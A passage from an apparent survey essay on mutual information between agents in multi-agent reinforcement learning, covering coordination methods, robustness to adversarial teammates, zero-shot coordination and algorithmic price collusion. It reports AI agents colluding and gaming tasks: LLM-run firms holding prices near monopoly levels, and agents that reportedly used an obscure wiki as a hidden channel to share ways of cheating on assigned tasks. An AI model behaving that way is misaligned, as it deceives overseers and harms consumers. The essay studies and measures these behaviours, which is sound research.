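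Raising the estimate on good episodes and lowering it on bad ones worked better than doing either alone. In another test, a team had already settled on one of the lower-reward animals. After two million steps, Li and colleagues began to lower the CLUB estimate, and the team's reward gradually rose above that of a team trained without this change. The purpose of lowering dependence here was to break a habit rather than to prepare agents for faulty or unfamiliar partners.

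Some evidence suggests that the form of mutual information matters too. With the two stores in place, mutual information between state and joint action gave better results than the measures that VM3-AC and SIC use, and better results than mutual information between an agent's behaviour and others' next states. It was also the best of the forms that Li and colleagues tried when they only raised the estimate. But in tasks with rare rewards, raising mutual information without the sorting made MADDPG worse than it was without a bonus. Li and colleagues explain that the bonus then outweighs the reward and the agents soon fall into poor routines.

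Li and colleagues also compared PMIC with GASIL, an earlier and simpler imitation method. In GASIL, a network learns to tell the team's current behaviour from its best past episodes, and the agents earn reward for making the two hard to distinguish. PMIC did better, but Li and colleagues say one likely reason is that GASIL makes no use of bad episodes. A fairer test would train a classifier to separate PMIC's good store from its bad one and reward agents for actions it classifies as good. If this method matched PMIC, the mutual information would be unnecessary. Most of PMIC's benefit appears to come from sorting episodes into good and bad, which the estimators turn into a reward at each step.

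Another way to escape poor conventions is to change how agents judge returns. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the team's return into a part for each agent's action and tracks the highest value each part has reached, whatever the teammates were doing. Agents then try the most promising actions more often. In the rescue game, the best payoffs for an agent that goes to A, B or C are 11, 7 and 6, so optimistic agents would both favour A, while agents that compare averages favour C. This method doesn't require an estimate of dependence, but when rewards are partly random, a single lucky result can make a bad action look good.

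### Newer ways to be selective

PMIC evaluates whole episodes or long stretches of them. Later researchers have tried to identify the moments when dependence helps. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) observe in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents can affect each other only in certain situations, so a method should determine when influence is possible as well as how strong it is.

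*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether the influence is useful. It estimates how an agent's present action affects its teammates over several future steps, using conditional mutual information and simulated changes to the action. It then rewards this influence selectively, with a gate based on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average in that situation. Suppose an agent's movement draws a teammate away from its post. The original influence reward is the same whether this helps or hurts the team. A gate based on advantage can withhold the bonus when the move was a mistake, without waiting for the episode to end. This depends on accurate estimates of advantage, which are hardest to obtain early in training, when agents in a game like Wildlife Rescue have seldom seen the best outcome.

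Not all recent work is selective. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on several tasks at once and raises the mutual information between the messages an agent sends and the actions it takes, so that teammates can anticipate what it will do. A network predicts the sender's action from the message, which gives a lower bound with the same two parts as VM3-AC's, an entropy and a prediction term. The method drops the entropy because it cannot be negative, so what remains is still a lower bound. As with TeamReg, however, an agent can raise it by always taking the same action, so the task reward has to discourage this. SIC also drops an entropy, but it is the entropy of the random signal, which the agents cannot change.

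*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) instead lets agents' actions depend on each other, with the ordinary reward determining how. A network connects the possible actions of different agents, so that each agent can take account of the others' choices when it acts. One test asks exactly $K$ of $N$ agents to choose a certain action. If four agents each choose it independently with probability one half, the best common value, exactly two of them do so only 37.5% of the time. A harder version also penalises agents with similar private signals when they make the same choice. In that version, the connected policies succeeded about 96% of the time, while the baselines failed in the same way as agents who go to C. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation, and it happens when an action looks good because it does tolerably well against many different partners.

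When the researchers cut the connections between agents and kept only those within each agent, the policies could no longer meet the two requirements reliably. The gain also appeared with two kinds of reinforcement learning, so it seems to come from the connections. These agents need their link to each other every time they act, unlike the predators that did equally well with a fixed input.

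## Reducing dependence to withstand faulty or unfamiliar partners

Agents that rely on each other for every action can all fail when one of them breaks down. Suppose a robot must turn left or right to reach a charging station. Its own camera shows the correct direction 80% of the time, and a teammate's signal shows it 95% of the time. The robot should follow the teammate as long as the teammate works. But if an attacker controls the teammate with probability $q$ and makes it always point the wrong way, following it succeeds with probability $0.95(1-q)$, which is below 80% once $q$ exceeds about 16%. If a faulty teammate only points at random, following it remains the better choice until $q$ reaches one third. The right amount of dependence therefore varies with how often partners fail and how much harm their failures do.

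In ordinary team training, partners never fail, so agents learn to rely on each other as if $q$ were zero. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) proposes MIR3 to correct this. MIR3 penalises agents whose actions depend too much on what they have observed.

### Preparing for attacks without practising against them

MIR3 is meant for teams that come under attack after training. An adversary takes control of some of the agents and learns whatever behaviour most reduces the team's reward. The remaining agents, the defenders, keep the policies they already have and don't know which teammates are hostile. The aim is to find policies $\pi$ that do well both with and without an attack:

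$$\max_\pi\Big[V_\pi+\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\min_{\pi_\alpha}V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(\phi)\Big].$$

Here $V$ is the team's expected total reward, $\phi$ specifies which agents the adversary controls, and $\pi_\alpha$ is the adversary's policy. With ten agents, there are 1,023 choices of $\phi$. Some earlier methods treat all of an agent's teammates as hostile, which can make the agent too cautious. Others train agents against many choices of $\phi$ and may not spend long enough on any of them.

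MIR3 trains only in games without an adversary and changes the reward at each step to

$$r_t-\lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t;\mathbf{a}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ contains the histories of all the agents (everything each has observed and done so far), $\mathbf{a}_t$ is their joint action, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The justification is a lower bound,

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[r_t-\lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t;\mathbf{a}_t)\big],$$

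in which $J$ is the objective above with added entropy terms, and the expectation on the right is over games without an attack.

The proof assumes that defenders choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with the actions' value to the team. The adversary has the opposite goal, so its probabilities shrink exponentially with the same value. Up to a constant, an action's log-probability under the adversary is therefore the negative of its log-probability under the defenders' policy, and the proof can replace the adversary's behaviour with an expression about the defenders. It then assumes that histories under attack are uniformly distributed when averaged over every $\phi$. Besides the ordinary reward and constants, the only remaining term is $H(\mathbf{a}_t|\mathbf{h}_t)-H(\mathbf{a}_t)$, which equals $-I(\mathbf{h}_t;\mathbf{a}_t)$.

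MIR3's developers acknowledge that the uniform assumption may not hold and that the bound can be loose. A more serious problem is that the derivation drops the team's reward under attack partway through. This step is valid if the reward has a fixed minimum that can go into the constant, but then a policy can raise the bound without earning more under attack. The case for MIR3 therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

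### Histories and actions, not pairs of actions

The penalty applies to the mutual information between what agents have observed and what they do, not between two agents' actions. Like PMIC's measure, this quantity can be high even when agents' actions are independent, for example when two agents each press a button for their own lamp.

The MIR3 paper describes penalising dependence between actions as the intuitive approach. MIR3 uses histories instead because a failed agent's mistakes change the environment, which changes what its teammates see later and how they respond. Comparing simultaneous actions could miss this delayed effect.

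The two quantities are still related. The data-processing inequality applies to histories as it does to states, so separate agents that use little of their histories can depend only a little on each other. The program that implements MIR3 is related to action dependence more directly. It doesn't estimate the joint quantity in the bound, but adds up a separate estimate for each agent, using CLUB, the upper-bound estimator that PMIC applies to bad episodes. For two agents with separate policies, the true values satisfy

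$$I(h_1;a_1)+I(h_2;a_2)=I(\mathbf{h};\mathbf{a})+I(a_1;a_2).$$

The sum thus includes the mutual information between the actions but does not isolate it. If the two agents with buttons responded to a single lamp that is on half the time, the joint quantity would be 1 bit and the dependence between their actions would add another, for a total of 2 bits. Agents with separate lamps have the same total. MIR3 therefore penalises reactions to an enemy or an obstacle as much as reactions to a teammate, and the ordinary reward must preserve the useful reactions.

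### Tests with soldiers and robots

The developers added MIR3 to MADDPG and to QMIX, another standard method of team training, and tested it on six StarCraft II battles. One hostile soldier made the usual battles unwinnable, so they gave the team extra soldiers, for example four against three enemies. They trained five teams with each method, froze them, and trained a new adversary to control each soldier in turn. MIR3 teams did better under attack than teams trained with any of the four rival methods tested, on all six battles and with both MADDPG and QMIX. They also did best when the adversary controlled two soldiers. The developers report these scores only in charts.

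In the four-against-three battle, the hostile soldier could lead ordinary MADDPG soldiers forward without shooting until the enemy killed them. MIR3 soldiers ignored it and kept concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. In a larger nine-against-eight battle, even MIR3 soldiers sometimes failed to attack the same target.

This resilience did not reduce performance in games without an attack, and a small penalty slightly improved it. But when the developers raised $\lambda$ above 0.0005 in the four-against-three battle, performance collapsed both with and without an attack, because the agents could no longer use what they saw. MIR3 added about 11% to MADDPG's training time in StarCraft.

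In another task, ten simulated robots had to gather in one place. Robots trained with MADDPG learned to form a tight group and wait for the others, which worked in training because the others always came. When a hostile robot stayed away, the group kept waiting. Robots trained with MIR3 chased it, although they had never met an adversary in training. The developers then transferred the policies to ten small wheeled robots in an arena two metres square. There, the robots did not chase the adversary, but they gathered without being drawn away, and their average reward was 14.29% higher than with the best competing method. The size of this improvement is hard to judge because a percentage difference in reward depends on where zero is set on the scale.

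The experiments are good evidence that the penalty makes teams more robust, but they don't show that weaker dependence between agents is the reason. Part of the penalty works as an entropy bonus, since it rewards agents for acting less predictably in each situation. The developers did not compare MIR3 with an entropy bonus alone, or with a penalty on dependence between actions. They expect methods that practise against an adversary to do better than MIR3 when only one or a few kinds of attack are possible.

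### InfoPG and the random piston

Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*. They designed InfoPG to raise mutual information between teammates and report that it can cope with a fraudulent agent. "Byzantine" refers to a classic computing problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may send false messages.

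InfoPG agents have action-conditional policies, meaning that each agent chooses its action partly based on what its teammates intend to do. Each agent first guesses its action from its own observation. It sends this guess to its neighbours as a list of numbers, receives theirs, and revises its own. After $k$ rounds, all the agents act. In the first round, an agent responds to its neighbours' initial guesses, and in the second it responds to guesses that already take account of other agents.

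The training rule has two versions. Basic InfoPG learns only from actions that turned out better than expected, so it can make a response to a neighbour more likely but never directly makes one less likely. Advantage InfoPG also learns from actions that turned out worse than expected, and makes those responses less likely.

Konan and colleagues argue that basic InfoPG raises mutual information because it raises a lower bound,

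$$\pi\log\pi\ \le\ I,$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of an agent's most likely action given its neighbour's action. But a probability is at most 1, so the left side is never above zero, and mutual information is never below zero. The bound is therefore true of every policy, and raising it guarantees nothing about $I$.

Their charts of mutual information average this bound with an upper bound, $2\log|A|+2\log\pi$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. If an agent with three actions always moves up, whatever its neighbour does, the true mutual information is zero. But the bounds are 0 and 3.17 bits, and their average is 1.58 bits, the highest value possible with three actions. The derivation excludes this case by assuming that all actions are equally common overall, but training does not enforce that. The curves may therefore rise because agents became more decisive, whether or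 not dependence increased.

The main test of resilience uses Pistonball, in which five pistons in a row move up, down or not at all to roll a ball from the right wall to the left. Each piston sees only its own surroundings and earns reward when the ball moves left above it. With all five pistons working, the averages over 100 test games were as follows:

| Method | Team reward | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
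| InfoPG | 7.47 | 17 |
| Advantage InfoPG | 7.33 | 28 |
| Influence reward with a learned model of others | 4.10 | 92 |
| Communication without rounds of reasoning | 1.06 | 136 |
| No communication | 0.89 | 138 |

The results favour letting agents exchange and revise their plans before they act. They are weaker evidence about mutual information, because the influence agents could not exchange plans.

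Konan and colleagues then made the middle piston move at random throughout training. Basic InfoPG and the influence reward both did much worse than before, while Advantage InfoPG held up best. Under Advantage InfoPG, the piston to the right of the faulty one barely changed its action probabilities when it took account of the faulty piston's signal, but changed them markedly when it took account of its other neighbour's. The two working pistons on the right learned to raise the ball and launch it over the faulty one. These policies suggest that the team withstood the fault because the working pistons ignored the unreliable one and kept responding to each other, so the experiment does not show that raising dependence makes a team resilient.

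InfoPG also has trouble with delayed effects, as Konan and colleagues acknowledge. In Co-op Pong, two paddles keep a ball in play, and the ball takes at least 19 time steps to cross from one to the other, so one paddle's current action is mostly irrelevant to the other. The researchers worked around this with a hub that passes on the action a paddle took when it hit the ball. They had to choose by hand which past action mattered, which supports the MIR3 developers' reason for looking at histories. Even with the hub, basic InfoPG scored about the same as communication without rounds of reasoning (0.127 against 0.13), though Advantage InfoPG reached 0.25.

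### Whether the two results conflict

MIR3 and Advantage InfoPG differ in almost every respect that matters for resilience:

| | MIR3 | Advantage InfoPG |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training | Weakens the link between histories and actions | Strengthens or weakens responses to neighbours, depending on results |
| Faulty agent's behaviour | As harmful as it can learn to be | Random |
| When the fault appears | After training | Throughout training |
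| Teammates can adapt | No | Yes |
| Agents exchange plans | No | Yes |

The results are compatible. When a piston is faulty throughout training, its neighbours can learn not to rely on it. MIR3's defenders have no such opportunity, so they need to depend less on all their teammates from the start. A teammate that acts randomly is also easier to ignore than one that has learned to mislead.

The results leave a practical disagreement about whether agents should depend slightly less on all partners or only less on those that prove unreliable. The selective approach loses less useful information, but agents must first experience the fault. One could compare the approaches by training pistons with each method while every piston works, then making one fail. Neither team ran this experiment, and agents trained with InfoPG might do badly in it, since they would have learned to rely on every neighbour.

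### Conventions that new partners do not share

A partner that works correctly can also cause failure if it follows a different convention. If one team of walkers always keeps left and another always keeps right, walkers within each team pass each other safely, but a walker from one team will always block a walker from the other. MIR3's penalty would not prevent this, because an agent that always does the same thing has zero mutual information between its history and its actions, and so receives the smallest possible penalty.

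Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without any practice together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. When agents from different training runs meet, they match only one time in nine on average, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can distinguish from the others.

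Other-Play finds such choices by randomly relabelling equivalent options for each agent during training, so that "the third lever" means nothing to its partner. Hu and colleagues also tried it in Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about which cards to play. Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The average scores, out of 25, were:

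| Training method | With training partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Also learning to predict which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second". Twenty people each played with two agents and averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the standard one.

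Language models have the same difficulty. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If strangers are equally likely to use the light in either way, relying on it earns nothing on average, while showing the animal always earns a net 5 points. Yet Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one.

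More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small open models usually paid to show the animal, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid much less often than the older GPT-5.2. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led agents to choose the safe 5 points consistently. But in games where partners could have formed a convention as they played, the same instruction made them too cautious to try.

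Agents trained separately can sometimes work well together. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five training runs did about as well with each other as with their own training partners. Dependence between agents' actions can also carry over to unfamiliar partners when it is based on something those partners can observe. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains agents to read where a partner's attention is directed and to settle on a shared choice during play. This worked better than competing methods in three games.

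### What tests with new partners measure

There appears to be no published measurement of mutual information between actions in these tests. Researchers usually report cross-play, the score when they pair agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this is a fair substitute for testing with independently written programs, and Other-Play scored almost the same either way, 4.89 against 4.85. Hu and colleagues tabulated how often an agent made each move after each of its partner's moves. Together with the frequencies of the partner's moves, these tables would be enough to calculate mutual information, but Hu and colleagues used them only to identify the agents' conventions.

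Mutual information might not reveal a failure, because it does not distinguish between opposite responses. An unfamiliar partner who plays a card when the hint means "discard", and discards when it means "play", gets the same value as a training partner, even though every response is wrong.

In the lever game, the mutual information between agents' actions depends on whether the data come from one training run or many. Within a single run, the agents pull the same lever every time, so their mutual information is zero. Pooled across many runs, it is about 3.17 bits for agents trained together, because each agent's lever can be predicted from its partner's, and zero for agents paired from different runs. The difference between these pooled values would measure how much of a team's behaviour depends on choices specific to its own training.

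The nearest existing measure is the convention gap, which *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates for Hanabi. It is the rate at which a player's cards should fail if hints have only their literal meaning, minus the rate at which they actually fail. A gap shows that partners' choices convey something more, but it doesn't measure how many bits. For agents trained to read past moves only literally, the gap was 1.6 percentage points, and it rose to 21.7 over four further levels of training that allowed progressively more interpretation. In an earlier three-player test in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which introduced these agents, the literal agents scored lower than Other-Play agents when playing with copies of themselves (20.52 against 23.98) but higher when playing with strangers (20.41 against 17.36).

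A larger gap does not mean better play. Human pairs had a gap of 26.2 points, larger than that of any of the agents, but they averaged 18.52 points a game, compared with 24.16 for the agents at the highest level, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026).

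## Whether dependence can tell cooperation from exploitation

Cuervo and Alzate treat dependence between actions as a feature of cooperative systems, and critics reply that actions can be just as strongly dependent when agents do harm. Part of this dispute can be settled mathematically, because mutual information is calculated only from the probabilities of actions and so cannot reflect what the actions are worth to anyone.

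### Swapping an agent's actions

Take any one-to-one rule $f$ that replaces each of an agent's actions with another, such as "go left whenever you would have gone right, and the reverse". If the agent follows this rule, it takes action $f(x)$ exactly as often as it used to take $x$, and the pair $(f(x),y)$ occurs exactly as often as $(x,y)$ used to. Every term in the sum for mutual information therefore keeps its value:

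$$I(f(X);Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=I(X;Y).$$

If one agent swaps its actions, the mutual information stays the same but the payoffs change, because each pair of actions now leads to a different result. Two teams can therefore have the same mutual information and very different payoffs. Dividing by the entropies doesn't help, since the swap leaves those unchanged too. Conditioning on the state doesn't help either, because the agent can make a separate swap in each state.

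The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Here are six ways in which a pair might play:

| Behaviour | Mutual information | Average points, first and second player |
|---|---|---|
| One coin decides whether both cooperate or both defect | 1 bit | 2 and 2 |
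| One coin decides which player defects while the other cooperates | 1 bit | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Each player tosses a separate coin | 0 bits | 2.25 and 2.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 0 bits | 3 and 3 |
| Both always defect | 0 bits | 1 and 1 |
| The first always defects, the second always cooperates | 0 bits | 5 and 0 |

Swapping cooperation and defection for one player turns the first row into the second. Both rows have 1 bit of mutual information, the most possible with two actions. In the first row the players always make the same choice, while in the second they take turns exploiting each other, which gives them a higher average payoff. The pairs at 0 bits include those with the highest and lowest combined payoffs, as well as the one with the most unequal payoffs. If the coin in the second row were biased so that the first player defected 90% of the time, the average payoffs would be 4.5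 and 0.5, and the mutual information would be 0.47 bits.

If the payoffs are known, mutual information of 1 bit rules out steady cooperation. This is the highest possible value in this game, so a pair that reaches it is missing its best result.

### Opponents who predict each other

Dependence can also arise between players who have nothing to gain from cooperating. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Suppose the second player shows heads half the time and the first has learned to predict every choice. The two players' actions then share 1 bit of mutual information, and the first player wins every round.

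If the first player predicts imperfectly but better than chance, the mutual information still rises with the opponent's losses. When the first player guesses right with probability $q$, it wins $2q-1$ pennies per round on average, and the mutual information is $1-H(q)$ bits. A player who guesses right 75% of the time wins half a penny per round, and the mutual information is 0.19 bits. At 90%, these rise to 0.8 pennies and 0.53 bits. The mutual information is zero when neither player can predict the other, which is when the game is fair.

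The mutual information also does not show who is winning. If the second player instead predicted the first player's choice and always showed the opposite side of the coin, it would still be 1 bit. Jaques and colleagues concede that influence may be non-cooperative, and this game is the clearest case because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### Sellers who learn to keep prices high

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm people outside their group. Economists have studied this with programs that set prices, using two prices as reference points. At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as it can be. Sellers who all charge the monopoly price have cooperated with each other, and their customers pay more than they would at the competitive price.

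Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of simple learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Each program could charge any of 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept updating an estimate of how much profit each of its own prices would eventually bring. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They chose prices at random at first and experimented less as they learned. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

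On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs' profits averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too, in one example by about 13%, from a shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices back to the earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut left the program that made it worse off more than 95% of the time. When the forced cut was small, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which is easier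 to explain as punishment than as a drift back to their usual prices. Programs without memory, which could not punish, earned little more than the competitive profit.

These sellers' policies depend heavily on each other's prices, but their prices often show no dependence. In 64% of sessions, both sellers ended up charging a constant price, so the mutual information between their prices was zero. Another 24% settled into a two-period cycle, which allows at most 1 bit, and 12% into longer cycles. The average profit gain was highest with constant prices, at 86%, compared with 85% for two-period cycles and 79% for longer ones. When a threat works, it is never carried out, so it does not show up in the ordinary record of prices.

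### Separate experiments that fall into step

In another study, dependence between sellers' prices drove those prices up. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers, each using a program that chose among 91 prices from \$0.10 to \$1.00. Each program observed only its own profit and treated the rival's effect on that profit as random noise. The programs used a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB), which always picks the price with the highest score. A price's score is its average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger for prices the program has seldom tried.

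The competitive price in this market was \$0.40 and the monopoly price \$0.80. The researchers varied the amount of random noise in profits, ran 500 simulations of two million periods at each level, and looked at the last 1,000 periods. With a lot of noise, the typical price was \$0.47, and the two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of simulations. With very little noise, the typical price was \$0.75, and the sellers' prices were within a cent in 69% of simulations.

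The demand formula shows why changing prices in step leads to high prices. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $p'$ sells $0.48-0.9p+0.6p'$ units. If both charge \$0.80, each earns 0.192. A seller that drops to \$0.60 alone would earn 0.252, so undercutting is profitable. But if the rival drops to \$0.60 in the same period, each earns only 0.180. A program with data only on joint moves will therefore estimate that the lower price earns less.

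Hansen and colleagues proved that this must happen in a simplified version with two prices, no noise and the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each program tries both prices once in the first two periods. Their records are then identical, whether they tried the prices in the same order or in opposite orders. UCB therefore gives both programs the same scores, and they choose the same price in every later period. Since both earn more when both charge the high price, the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero.

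As the two sellers charge the low price less often, the mutual information between their prices shrinks. When they charge it 5% of the time, always together, their prices share 0.29 bits. At 1%, they share 0.08 bits. Anyone who measured dependence late in the process would therefore find little of it, even if it had already led the sellers to charge the high price.

Two further tests support this explanation. When both sellers instead experimented at random 1% of the time, prices stayed near \$0.41 at every noise level. When one seller copied the other's price, the pair charged about as much as a monopolist using the same method would have.

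Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extended the analysis to a wider range of such programs in the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs that follow the same deterministic method always end up cooperating, while two that keep experimenting at random never do in the long run. The outcome depends on how often, when one player chooses an action, the other chooses it too. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players use each action half the time and match on 80% of rounds. A program then earns an average of 2.4 points when it cooperates and 1.8 when it defects, so it learns to cooperate. If they match on only 20% of rounds, it earns 0.6 when it cooperates and 4.2 when it defects, so it learns to defect. The mutual information is 0.28 bits in both cases.

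In some market models, sellers' prices become correlated even when their initial experiments are independent. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers first experiment separately, then repeatedly estimate demand and set the price that looks best. In this second phase, their prices become correlated and rise above the competitive level. Prices can also be high without this correlation. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a result in which one seller uses a standard learning method and the other maximises its own revenue. Prices come close to the monopoly level, although neither seller responds to the other's actions.

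### Why parallel prices do not prove an agreement

In United States competition law, as Douglas and colleagues explain, a finding of illegal collusion often requires some evidence of intentional coordination, an "exchange of wills". Parallel pricing alone isn't enough, because sellers who have never been in contact may have good reasons to charge the same price. Two petrol stations on one street will both raise their prices when the wholesale cost goes up, and each would be foolish to ignore the price on the other's sign. Competition also pushes sellers of the same product towards a single price, so a rule against parallel prices would catch many firms that were competing.

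Courts sometimes look for further circumstantial evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors", such as attempts to set up regular communication, or conduct that goes against a firm's own interest unless the others have agreed to do the same. Douglas and colleagues point out that their programs show none of these. Each program acts only on its own past choices and profits, and has no information that a rival exists.

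For economists such as Calvano and colleagues, collusion requires both high prices and a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it unprofitable to cut them. High prices alone are not proof, because sellers may charge too much simply by failing to learn what is best for them. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs meet this standard without the kind of agreement that antitrust policy usually targets. Hansen and colleagues' programs have neither such a scheme nor an agreement, but customers can still end up paying close to the monopoly price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats anti-competitive pricing by algorithms as the broader category and collusion as the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains the high prices.

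Data from real markets are harder to interpret than simulations. Hansen and colleagues re-examined the prices of 830 popular products on Amazon and calculated the correlation between the prices of each product's top two sellers. The correlations clustered near 0 and near 1. For products with steadier demand, the correlations tended to be higher and the top two sellers tended to charge more relative to other sellers, as expected from the simulations. But the median correlation was highest, at 0.54, for pairs in which neither seller appeared to use software that tracks competitors' prices, and it was 0.14 for pairs in which both appeared to. Hansen and colleagues could not observe the sellers' programs or costs, and they do not attribute the pattern to their mechanism alone.

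An investigator with access to the sellers' programs can look for punishment directly. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) measures the total variation distance between the probabilities a seller gives to its actions after a rival has kept to the usual price and those it gives after the rival has departed from it. With two prices, this is the absolute difference in the probability of charging the high one. A seller that charges the high price 95% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second has a distance of 0.75. This measure detects threats that never appear in the record of prices. Like mutual information, the distance has no sign, so the investigator must still check whether the response hurts the rival.

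### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices without training in the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four models each run one of four competing firms for 200 periods. Lee told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination or undercutting. Lee adapted these instructions from an experiment by Fish and colleagues with pairs of GPT-4 agents. The models could not communicate, but each received all four prices for the last 20 periods and could leave itself a short plan. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, and ran each combination of models 20 times.

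The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In markets where all four firms used the same model, the results over the last 50 periods were as follows:

| Model | Average price | Profit gain (0% competitive, 100% monopoly) | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

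Lee did not calculate mutual information, but it can be roughly inferred from the price records. Once a market settled, the four firms typically charged the same price to the cent and left it there, so the mutual information would be zero bits. This was true of the Claude markets near the monopoly price and of four Gemini markets that froze at 3.00, a price so high that customers left and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. GPT firms kept adjusting to stay near each other's prices, so their markets were the most likely to show dependence to the end. These firms earned less than competitive firms would have, and their customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

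The firms also retaliated less often than Calvano and colleagues' programs did. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, that firm lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. For Claude firms, the figure was 18%. High prices in these markets apparently depended less on punishment than on the firms' shared habit of leaving prices unchanged.

When Lee mixed the models, the firms did not share the gains equally. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the others usually did, and markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude or DeepSeek firms were more profitable than expected from markets where each model played alone. But Gemini's partners settled a few cents below it and took more of the customers. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The firm that did most to raise the price gained less than those that followed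 it, so even among the colluding sellers, cooperation and exploitation were hard to separate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a similar division of roles between models of different sizes, with the larger one keeping the price high and the smaller one following. In some of that paper's settings, a plain instruction not to collude lowered prices.

How a firm sets up its model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set one price each period could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and only occasionally set probabilities for different prices moved towards the competitive level when they played each other. In some mixed pairs, one model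 set a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less. The first then briefly cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Prices in such a pair depend on each other and keep changing, yet both sellers can stay above cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they warn that the sellers' profits may come at consumers' expense.

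### Messages on a wiki

The best-documented case of reported collusion among language-model agents outside markets came to light in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German wiki as a message board to share ways of cheating on tasks the company had set them, and that OpenAI called the incident an instance of misalignment.

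Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested the public record of the wiki's edits for coordination. The main test, which does not use mutual information, counts how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents. It then compares this count with the count after shuffling the agents' names at random.

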